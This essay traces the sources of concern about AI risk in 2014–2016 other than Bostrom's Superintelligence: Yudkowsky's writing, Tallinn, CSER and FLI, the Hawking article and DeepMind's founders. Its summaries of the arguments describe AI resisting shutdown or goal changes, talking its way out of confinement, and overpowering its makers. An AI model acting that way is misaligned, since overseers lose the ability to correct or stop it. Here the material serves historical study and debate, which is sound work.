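# What raised concern about AI risk in 2014–2016 apart from the book Superintelligence

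## The book, and what it means for a channel to be independent of it

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is a book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Its main concern is AI risk, which here means the danger that advanced AI escapes human control and does catastrophic harm. Within a year of publication, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had praised it, Musk had given $10 million for research into keeping AI safe, and journalists were writing columns to debunk the worry.

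Other people were also warning about AI risk, some of them years before the book, so the order of events doesn't show that the book caused all the attention that followed. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI; the founders of the London company DeepMind; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; the physicist Stephen Hawking; and Musk himself. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, which gave the public another reason to think about AI. A channel is any person, text or event that led people to take AI risk seriously. How much attention would these channels have brought if Bostrom's book had never appeared?

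### What the book argues

Oxford University Press published the book in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 3 September. BillK (2014) gave both dates in a post headed *Superintelligence*, sent on 16 July to the mailing list of the Extropians, who want to extend human life and abilities through technology. BillK thought nobody on the list had mentioned the book yet.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, whatever that end is. Under his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, with some caveats. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's review of the book, gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count blades of grass. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine will usually do better at achieving its final goal,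 whatever that is, if it survives, keeps that goal, gets smarter, improves its technology and acquires resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make no more of them if somebody switches it off, and fewer if somebody gives it another goal, so it has a reason to prevent both even without fear or malice.

The rest of the case depends heavily on speed. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does most of the improving itself, the effort rises with its ability. Growth could then become fast enough for one project to get far ahead of all the others. A machine in that position with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to stop its makers from correcting it and the power to do so. The makers must therefore solve the control problem beforehand.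 Bostrom spends much of the book on safeguards that look adequate but turn out to be dangerous, such as building a machine that can only answer questions.

Brundage collects objections from three critics of the premise about speed. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence consists of many separate skills and can't be improved all at once, so a single project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who went through the book chapter by chapter, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might stop both machines and people from progressing further.

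A more philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine might turn out to be good, if there are moral truths and anyone who grasps them is motivated to act on them. Bostrom replies that a strong enough goal could override that motivation, that a machine might be very good at achieving its goals without ever acquiring moral beliefs, and that it might have nothing resembling beliefs or desires at all. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) expects committed believers in moral truth to reject the first of these replies, but considers the uncertainty and the stakes reason enough to proceed as if Bostrom were right.

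None of this refutes the more modest claim that making such machines safe may be hard enough to justify starting now, even if they are decades away. Brundage thought many newspaper critics had missed this claim.

### The baseline

The baseline is the attention that AI risk would have received if the book had never come out but everything else up to July 2014 had gone as it did. Bostrom's papers would still be in print, his institute would still be open, and DeepMind would still be doing its research.

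"Earlier" compares dates. If newspapers gave the subject as much space in January 2015 as they would otherwise have given it only in January 2016, the book brought that level of attention forward by a year. "Larger" compares amounts on one date. If twice as many people took AI risk seriously at the end of 2015 as would have done without the book, the book doubled the attention. A book can bring attention forward considerably and still leave little lasting increase, because attention might have reached the same level later without it. The arithmetic comes later because it depends on what each channel would have done alone.

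### Three grades of independence

By the mildest test, a channel is independent of the book if it would have had much the same effect had the book never been published. Dates settle many cases, since a warning from May 2014 could hardly have drawn on a book published that July unless the speaker had seen the manuscript. A later warning can also pass, but showing that it does requires evidence of where the speaker got the idea.

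A channel can pass that test and still owe a great deal to Bostrom, who had been writing about superintelligence since 1997 and running a research institute since 2005. A channel is independent of Bostrom only if it did not draw on his earlier papers or on that institute. It is independent of the circle only if it did not grow out of the group around Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the donors who paid for their work. A channel that is independent of the circle passes all three tests, because Bostrom belongs to the circle and wrote the book.

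Strictly, only a channel's independence of the book matters for the baseline, because a world without the book would still include Bostrom and his allies. But Bostrom would have put the time into papers and talks, and his allies would have pressed the case in other ways, so a channel that runs through them might have been stronger without the book. Contact between people also affects how much their agreement shows. Five people who reach the same worry separately are much better evidence that people were ready to worry than five who had been talking to one another.

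### What Bostrom had published by 2012

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), drafted in 1997, defined superintelligence much as the book does and made the case that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom put the brain's processing power at about 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ from the retina. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom estimated that if computers kept doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, they would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and his own between 2015 and 2024.

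That paper was about timing. Five years later, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) discussed the danger and contained much of the later argument. A machine whose sole goal is to make paperclips would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal", and might turn the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. A machine confined to a text terminal might talk its keepers into letting it out. Because the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, the choice of the machine's top goal was of the utmost importance. Readers of the book might be surprised that Bostrom also recommended building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect people from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

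By May 2012, Bostrom (2012) had set out both of the book's central theses in *The Superintelligent Will*, under their present names and with the same five sub-goals. He showed that even a modest goal gives no protection, since a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then go on acquiring resources for ever to recheck the count. He also concluded that people are potential threats to such a machine and are made of material it could use. *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the orthogonality thesis by Bostrom's colleague Armstrong, starts from the 2012 paper. When the book came out, the reviewer in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* found little difference between its case for that thesis and the one in the 2012 paper.

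Even the comparison that opens the publisher's description of the book was several years old. Bostrom (2009) used nearly the same one to open a short piece, also titled *Superintelligence*, which answered the yearly question that the website Edge puts to scientists and writers. The piece began by saying that people owe their dominance to their brains and not to their muscles or teeth.

Anyone who became worried about AI in 2013 could therefore have got the core of the argument from Bostrom without the book. In Brundage's judgement, the book gave a clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive treatment of a topic previously covered mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and a few books by journalists. But the argument had been in print for years without making headlines, so publication alone was clearly not enough to draw wide attention. Either the book did something the papers could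 not, or progress in AI had made people readier to listen by 2014, and probably both were true.

### The circle

Bostrom did not work these ideas out alone. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025), a journalist's account of people who work to prevent catastrophes, describes how he joined the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and corresponded there with Yudkowsky. In August 1998 Bostrom posted a definition of superintelligence to the list (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*). He and Yudkowsky later wrote a paper together. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Yudkowsky on how a confined machine might escape and on how to make a machine friendly, and his 2012 paper quotes Yudkowsky at length. It is often impossible to tell whose idea a later reader picked up, which is the practical reason for testing whether a channel is independent of the whole circle as well as of Bostrom.

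Four institutes recur in what follows:

- FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute, was Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which opened in 2005 with part of a gift from the entrepreneur James Martin and closed in April 2024.
- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute.
- CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, is the creation of the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype whose donation set it up, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*.
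- FLI, the Future of Life Institute, began in 2014 with five founders, among them Tallinn again and the physicist Max Tegmark, as the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists them.

Tallinn helped to found two of the four and, by Ough's account, occasionally visited a third, FHI. There were financial links too. Brundage notes that $1.5 million of the $10 million Musk gave for safety research went toward a centre led by Bostrom. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* even claimed that Gates, Hawking and Musk, whom the public heard as three separate voices, were all responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. The column gives no evidence of who approached whom, so its claim is a lead to check for each of the three men.

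### A channel that passes one test and fails two

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published an article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, under a headline that began with Hawking's name (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). They warned that creating AI could be the last great event in human history as well as the biggest. The article appeared two months before the book, so it passes the test of independence.

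The article is less clearly independent of Bostrom's earlier work than of the book. The authors trace the idea of a machine that keeps improving itself to the mathematician Irving Good in 1965 and the writer Vernor Vinge, and they never mention Bostrom. But in the version The Independent printed, they complain that little serious research on the problem is done outside four non-profit institutes: CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI.

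Naming FHI proves only that the authors knew of it. Tegmark's vocabulary is stronger evidence. In *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*, an interview Muehlhauser conducted for MIRI in early 2014, Tegmark spoke of "x-risk", short for existential risk, a term from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, and of "unfriendly AI", which is Yudkowsky's term. So the article fails this test, though the evidence is circumstantial, because Good's idea was fifty years old and the authors could have reached it without any influence from Oxford.

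The article almost certainly came from within the circle. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted when announcing it that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, and CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* also called the three its advisers. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, lists Wilczek as a speaker at FLI's public launch on 24 May, on a panel with Tallinn. All four authors thus had a tie to an institute that Tallinn had co-founded, within three weeks of the article's publication. The article would have run even if the book had never appeared, but it is not evidence that people outside the circle were getting worried.

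### The channels in order

The table places the main events before or after the book's British publication. Yudkowsky has no row because his writing on the subject began in 2000. The dates for the Future of Life Institute's conference come from its *Our history*. An event in the lower half is not necessarily a consequence of the book. AlphaGo's match would have taken place without it, and Musk appears in both halves.

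| Date | Event | Before or after the book |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Before |
| April–May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their article, first in the Huffington Post and then in The Independent | Before |
| 24 May 2014 | FLI holds its launch at MIT | Before |
| June 2014 | Musk warns of dangers from AI in a television interview | Before |
| 3 July 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes the book in Britain | – |
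| August 2014 | Musk recommends the book on Twitter | After |
| 3 September 2014 | The American edition appears | – |
| October 2014 | Musk, speaking at MIT, likens building AI to summoning a demon | After |
| November 2014 | Russell sets out his own case for concern on the website Edge | After |
| December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race | After |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI gathers AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico | After |
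| January 2015 | Musk pledges $10 million to FLI for safety research | After |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one | After |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes a report on the future of AI | After |

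## Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the people it reached, 2000–2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for more than a decade when *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. He never attended college and published mostly online, so few academics read him. But some of his readers had money or standing, and they went on to found institutes and back companies that later helped make AI risk a public subject. All of that would have happened without the book, but it is much less clear how far the argument about AI's dangers would have spread.

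### From building AI to making it safe

In 2000, Yudkowsky intended MIRI to build a safe advanced AI, which he expected to do enormous good, but he also saw the danger. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes what Yudkowsky then called his default scenario, in which an AI that can rewrite itself soon becomes far more capable than people and gains nearly absolute physical power over the world. Yudkowsky thought this power was unavoidable, so the outcome depended entirely on what the AI chose to do with it.

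His answer was "Friendly AI", meaning a machine whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he proposed a machine whose main goal is to become friendlier, and which treats its current idea of friendliness as a guess to correct from experience. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) addressed whose values the machine should serve. Yudkowsky proposed that it should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only where those improved wishes agree. Burden points out that Yudkowsky left much open, such as how much agreement is enough, but that he meant the proposal as a philosophy of design, not a blueprint.

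MIRI later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and began working on the safety problems it would pose. Burden finds no clear date for the change, and adds that Yudkowsky himself regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. The year 2000 is therefore a slightly misleading start date for his writing as a source of concern about AI risk, because MIRI began as a project of AI enthusiasts and the warning that later readers encountered took several more years to develop.

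### The argument in the 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky's most academic statement of that warning is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Oxford University Press published the volume, and Bostrom co-edited it.

The chapter starts by warning against imagining an AI as a kind of person. Yudkowsky argues that people's minds resemble one another because people share a brain design, but the range of possible minds is vastly wider, so human motives are no guide to what a machine will want. He mocks forecasts that assume an AI will do something because it could, using the example of a superintelligence able to bake cheesecakes the size of cities. The future won't be full of giant cheesecakes unless the machine also wants to make them. He applies this to optimists and pessimists alike, since an AI able to cure every disease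 or wipe out humanity won't necessarily do either.

He then discusses how quickly AI might improve, using an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In Fermi's reactor this number was 1.0006, so the reaction doubled about every 1,155 generations. At 0.9994, it would have halved about as quickly and died out. Yudkowsky suggests that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. Progress would accelerate if each improvement an AI makes to itself led on average to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size, but would die out if it led to slightly less. An AI could then look unimpressive for years and become overwhelmingly capable soon after crossing the threshold.

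The builders therefore have to choose the right goal beforehand, and Yudkowsky describes two ways they could fail. They may choose a bad goal, as people have done with political utopias, or they may choose a good one but build a system that does something else. He illustrates the second failure with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the photographs perfectly but failed in use. It had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days.

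With most technologies, engineers find such mistakes and fix them. Yudkowsky claims that they might not get the chance with AI, because a machine much more capable than its makers could use the matter they are made of for its own purposes, without hating them. He held to this view in a Spectator interview many years later (credited to Phillips and Yudkowsky), saying he worried that a small mistake with something much smarter than people would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again, though he did not think that anything smarter than people must destroy them.

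Nearly every step of Yudkowsky's argument has a counterpart in the book, so a reader who knew his work well would have found the core of its case familiar. The point about cheesecakes corresponds to the orthogonality thesis, the reactor to Bostrom's account of an AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and the lack of a second chance to the control problem. Bostrom also discusses coherent extrapolated volition and credits Yudkowsky with it. Burden treats the book as the culmination of this period and as a collection of its ideas. Bostrom covered more ground, including other routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain in software, and a longer examination of safeguards. He also wrote in the manner of an Oxford philosopher.

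Yudkowsky and Bostrom also share the weakness of usually treating a superintelligence as something that picks whatever action best serves a fixed goal. Burden objects that people, the most generally intelligent creatures known, don't obviously behave that way, and that nobody knows whether a generally intelligent machine would.

### The blogs and the Harry Potter novel

Yudkowsky found most of his audience through blogging, since few people read chapters in academic collections. He began in November 2006 on *Overcoming Bias*, a site he shared with Robin Hanson, and for more than two years he posted almost every day on probability, the psychology of error, evolution, ethics and AI. The collected posts became known as the Sequences. He had decided that people dismissed his argument about AI largely because they reasoned badly about unfamiliar things, so he set out to teach reasoning first.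 Hanson wasn't persuaded about AI, and at the end of 2008 the two debated on the blog how quickly an AI could improve itself.

In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could write their own posts. A short timeline by Globaia describes a community devoted to training its members' reasoning. Many members, according to the timeline, concluded that the best use of a well-trained mind was to work on AI, though it gives no numbers.

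*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published online in instalments from February 2010, probably reached more people than anything else he wrote. In the novel, a scientist raises Harry, who runs experiments on magic at Hogwarts. The story hardly mentions AI, but it served as an advertisement for LessWrong, where curious readers would soon find the posts about AI. They might need months to get from the novel to the warnings about AI risk, and many surely never did.

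### Jaan Tallinn and the founding of CSER

Tallinn's path is the easiest to trace among these readers, because he has described it several times. In 2009 a lawsuit began between Skype's founders and the private equity firms that had bought shares in it. Tallinn was on the opposite side from the company, which kept him away from his daily work there for about half a year. He told Edge that he looked for other important things to do during that time and came across Yudkowsky's writings. He was struck by the claim that powerful AI will not turn out well by default, and that people must work to make it do so.

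Tallinn was more specific in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), an onstage conversation with Nathan Labenz. He said he had been persuaded by recursive self-improvement, the runaway process that Yudkowsky had compared to a reactor. Tallinn knew the idea was Irving Good's, but he had met it in Yudkowsky's posts on *Overcoming Bias*, and he credited their clarity. As a programmer, he went through the argument as if hunting for bugs and found it solid. By 2018 he was less sure of it. He had come to think it plausible that machines might match or surpass people without understanding their own workings. In that case there would be no sudden takeoff, though people would still no longer be the best planners on the planet. He said he missed the days when there was one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong.

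Tallinn met Yudkowsky and began giving money, first to a few organisations and over the next decade to between ten and twenty. He also introduced the organisations to one another. He told Edge that his ethics led him to work where his own contribution would make the most difference. He thought he could change little about inequality or global warming but a great deal about AI risk, which almost everyone was ignoring.

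Jaan Tallinn thought his reputation was worth at least as much as his money. As a founding engineer of Skype, he could get a hearing from people who would not have listened to Yudkowsky, so he restated Yudkowsky's arguments to them in his own words. In the 2018 conversation, he said that people had needed "some kind of brand" on these arguments before they would take them seriously.

Tallinn's best example is Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher, who wrote an essay for the New York Times about how he came to the subject. According to Tallinn, Price wrote there that he had heard the arguments many times before, and began to take them seriously because somebody known for being practical in software did. This is close to a controlled comparison, since only the person making the arguments changed. Tallinn has some interest in telling the story this way, but the Berggruen Institute's biography,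 *Huw Price*, also traces Price's interest to a chance encounter with Tallinn. Riley's notes to a podcast interview with Price, *Episode 61*, date the founding of CSER to 2012.

When Price's essay appeared, a reader posted it to LessWrong as *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*. The reader found nothing in it that would be new to the site, but was interested to see the subject getting more mainstream attention. Before *Superintelligence* was published, Price, a Cambridge professor, was already giving newspaper readers roughly what LessWrong had been discussing for years.

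Yudkowsky was only one influence on CSER. Its third founder, Martin Rees, had published *Our Final Century*, a book about the catastrophes that technology might bring, in 2003. Burden notes that Rees was sceptical about superintelligent machines in the book. Rees placed the leading proponents of a "singularity", a moment when technological progress becomes too fast to follow, at the edge of the visionary fringe or beyond it, and compared their belief to the Christian expectation of the Rapture. He would very likely have kept warning about engineered viruses without Yudkowsky's writing. Tallinn brought Yudkowsky's argument about AI to CSER, where the other founders had the standing to make the argument respectable. He also helped to found FLI two years after CSER was founded.

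### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind's first investor

From 2006 to 2012 MIRI also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference of scientists, futurists and investors. Many came more for the promise of AI than for the danger. The best-known speaker was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who confidently expects the singularity in 2045 and is far more optimistic than Yudkowsky about keeping AI under control. Bostrom spoke at the first Summit. Labenz remembers Tallinn telling the audience at a later Summit, around 2010, that he had just finished what would probably be the most successful project of his life and was trying to work out what to do next.

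DeepMind's founders also met Peter Thiel through the Summit. Thiel, a technology investor, was already one of MIRI's main donors. The fullest account comes from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), as *Book Review* retells it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money in America. Legg already knew Yudkowsky's circle and took Hassabis to the Summit, where he introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who invested.

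Other accounts agree about the introduction but differ on how much it mattered. Alton's *The end is nigh*, in The Spectator, says only that Yudkowsky "played a role" in it. Mallaby himself gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund. According to *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Shortform's summary of a podcast interview, he said that Nosek championed DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end. A LessWrong review of Mallaby's history, also headed *Book review*, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was unfashionable, but by late 2012 was unwilling to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

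These accounts are consistent. Yudkowsky got the founders an introduction, and Nosek and Thiel then invested because they liked unpopular bets. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Thiel invested out of fear of AI. But most of the detail comes from Mallaby, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Tallinn's fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He gave these details in the comments to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, correcting a LessWrong post's suggestion that he and Thiel had funded the company from the start. He also served as an investor director, according to the biography in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020). Someone Yudkowsky had persuaded therefore had a voice inside DeepMind before Google bought it, although Legg had been thinking about the danger for years and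 hardly needed Tallinn to raise it.

### What Sam Altman said

Sam Altman, who co-founded the AI company OpenAI in 2015, wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do most of what a human mind can. Altman added that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

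Altman was at least partly needling a critic. As Smoking Robot remarks, Yudkowsky seemed to want nothing to do with the push toward AGI, so he probably didn't welcome the compliment. Altman also wrote the post more than seven years after OpenAI's founding. He credits Yudkowsky with making people want to build AGI, which is different from making them afraid of it, though in OpenAI's case the two motives are hard to separate. Alton repeats the remark about OpenAI as a fact about Yudkowsky's importance but adds no evidence. It is reasonable to conclude that some of OpenAI's founders knew Yudkowsky's ideas well before 2015, but Altman's post can't establish how much those ideas influenced them.

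### How small the circle was

Despite these connections, Yudkowsky's following was small. In the early 2010s MIRI operated on roughly $1 million a year, compared with the $10 million that Musk gave for safety research in January 2015. It employed a handful of people, and for most of the period Yudkowsky did much of the research himself. Hiring Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein as researchers in the spring of 2014 was a large expansion by its standards.

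LessWrong's yearly survey, which gives a rough idea of the site's committed readership, drew 1,090 responses in 2011 and 1,636 in 2013. Far more people read the site than filled in the long questionnaire, and still more read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Even so, the community was about the size of an active hobby group. Survey responses grew by about a fifth a year, and at that rate the community would have taken about four years to double.

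Very few AI researchers took part. Labenz recalled in 2018 that eight or ten years earlier the subject had been too weird for any respectable, tenured computer science professor to worry about. Tallinn, who spent those years trying to change this, told Edge that such arguments had tended to attract cranks, especially in the beginning. Holden Karnofsky, who assessed unusual causes for a living as co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined MIRI in 2012 and declined to recommend it.

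Journalists mostly ignored Yudkowsky, and those who noticed him could misunderstand him. The science writer John Horgan, who was more curious about him than most reporters were, first interviewed him in 2008 without knowing that Yudkowsky's main message was a warning about AI. Horgan later admitted, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that the interview had gone badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. He found Yudkowsky's beliefs as preposterous as belief in the resurrection of Jesus, and thought his writing had the arrogance of the self-taught.

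### A common source, or a small circle?

On one reading of this history, much of the seemingly independent alarm in 2014 came from Yudkowsky's writing. His writing persuaded Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and FLI. Those institutes had ties to Hawking and to the three other people who wrote the article that The Independent published under his name that May. Yudkowsky's writing also helped bring DeepMind its first investor and, according to Altman, helped bring about OpenAI. If this reading is right, the public was hearing one argument from several people, and would have heard most of it without Superintelligence.

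The other reading starts from Price, who had heard the arguments many times and ignored them until he heard them from Tallinn. If most professionals were like Price, Yudkowsky's writing could have kept winning over programmers for another decade without making headlines, and wider concern depended on having enough respectable people to repeat the arguments. On this reading, Superintelligence matters a great deal, because it let an Oxford professor persuade thousands of readers at once, when Tallinn had been persuading people one conversation at a time.

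The evidence supports the first reading on where the ideas came from and the second on how they spread. This doesn't show that the respectable person had to be Bostrom, or that the ideas had to arrive in a book. By the spring of 2014 Tallinn had recruited Price and Rees, and Hawking and Russell were advising CSER. These people would have kept talking about AI risk without the book. But in the five years after Tallinn first read Yudkowsky, they had produced two institutes, a few newspaper articles and very little money for research. Concern would have grown slowly through this channel alone. Faster growth would have required someone much more famous or a startling advance in AI.

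Yudkowsky's influence was clearly independent of the book, since Tallinn's involvement, the founding of CSER and the introduction to Thiel all came years before it. It was only partly independent of Bostrom. Yudkowsky developed his ideas about Friendly AI largely on his own, but he and Bostrom were old correspondents, Bostrom edited the volume containing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and FHI sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Tallinn came across the argument. Bostrom also drew on Yudkowsky in his papers and in the book. Yudkowsky's influence cannot be independent of the circle, because he was one of the people at its centre.

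## DeepMind's founders and the 2014 sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had already written that a superintelligent machine might bring about a nightmare, and in 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. When the founders sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, six months before *Superintelligence* was published, they made Google promise to set up an ethics and safety board. For a few weeks, reporters tried to work out what had worried the founders.

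### Legg's thesis

Legg, a New Zealander, worked as a software engineer before returning to university in 2003. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, examined AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised. AIXI considers every computable account of the world it might be in, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but Legg and Hutter used the same ideas to define a measure of intelligence:

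Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones. The measure covers only how well an agent obtains reward, and a high score does not guarantee that the agent's success would be good for anyone else.

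Legg took up that problem at the end of the thesis. He first argued that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines in the foreseeable future. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on 10¹⁴ connections each carrying about 100 signals a second. Bostrom's 1997 figure was ten times higher. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 reached 10¹⁵. Legg thought that if his estimate was a hundred times too low, a powerful enough computer would be about ten years away.

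He then asked whether building such a machine was a good idea. By his definition, it could achieve a vast range of goals almost anywhere, which would bring it close to absolute power, and power amplifies the intentions behind it. He observed that ethical thinking usually lags behind technology. If people waited until superintelligence seemed imminent, they would have no time to think it through, so he argued that even a small chance of its arrival justified starting early. He thought that with careful preparation it might bring unprecedented prosperity.

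This discussion is only about two pages long, and Legg says much less in it than Bostrom does in his book about why a machine's goals might go wrong. But Legg wrote it six years before the book, when, as he noted, the subject was close to taboo among AI researchers.

### What Legg told LessWrong in 2011

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, began emailing questions to AI researchers to find out how seriously academics took AI risk. Legg replied that, assuming no war or disaster held up progress, human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

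Kruel also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg answered that extinction would probably happen "eventually", and that technology would likely play a part. He added that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second.

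Legg was less sure than Yudkowsky about a sudden takeoff. He expected the people who had built a human-level machine to make it much more capable before it began improving itself. Self-improvement might then be very fast, or it might be impossible because each further gain would take far more computing power than the last. He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem in trying to prove AI safe beforehand. Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he expected purely abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky.

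Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low, but that the main obstacle was cultural rather than financial. He predicted that serious study would stay on the fringe until AI progressed and people began to believe they might live to see human-level machines. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, companies and governments might be secretly panicking and starting an arms race.

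This was in effect a forecast of the baseline, three years before the book. Legg expected concern to follow progress in AI. If he was right, achievements such as AlphaGo's would eventually have worried researchers even without Bostrom's book. But he didn't say when, so we can't tell from his forecast how long it would have taken.

### Where the founders' concern came from

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he arrived at his forecast of 2028 more than twenty years earlier, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil is an optimist, so the book explains Legg's date better than it explains his worry.

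Legg's worry about AI has more to do with Yudkowsky's circle than with Bostrom. In his thesis, Legg called MIRI, then named the Singularity Institute, perhaps the premier organisation working on the safety of powerful AI. He described Yudkowsky's ideas about Friendly AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The thesis's closing discussion mentions Bostrom only in a short list of notable people who had warned about AI, along with Martin Rees and the computer scientist Bill Joy. Legg also won a $10,000 prize that carried the institute's name, according to The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence*, an announcement of a talk he gave in London in October 2009. The last topic on the talk's programme was whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

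Hassabis, who met Legg in 2009 when both were researchers at University College London, left much less on record. Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, so it probably reflects how he remembers those years, which is weaker evidence than something he wrote at the time. According to Mallaby, Hassabis never belonged to the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a single project had the best chance of making AI safe. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build AI.

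In public, Hassabis mostly talked about what AI could do for people. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis's appearance at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, where he argued that engineers should copy the brain's general methods rather than its wiring. He had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel. He later told a newspaper that he expected AGI to master problems such as cancer and climate change.

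Legg's concern was plainly independent of the book and largely independent of Bostrom, since he could have got everything in his two pages from Irving Good, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. The company's independence from Bostrom is less certain. When the sale became public, one LessWrong commenter recalled that FHI had talked to DeepMind about safety standards some time before. DeepMind was clearly not independent of the circle, because Legg had learned from MIRI's work, Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to Thiel, and Jaan Tallinn had invested in the company.

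### The conditions of the sale

Google paid between $400 million and $600 million for DeepMind, depending on the report. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. According to Hodson, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, which senior barristers in London had drawn up. Under the agreement, an Ethics Board rather than Google would control the core technology if DeepMind ever created AGI.

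Hodson's source for this was one unnamed person familiar with the deal. A second unnamed source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, though Google never published the names of the board's members. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. A board that includes the founders protects their control of the company as well as the public, and they may well have wanted both.

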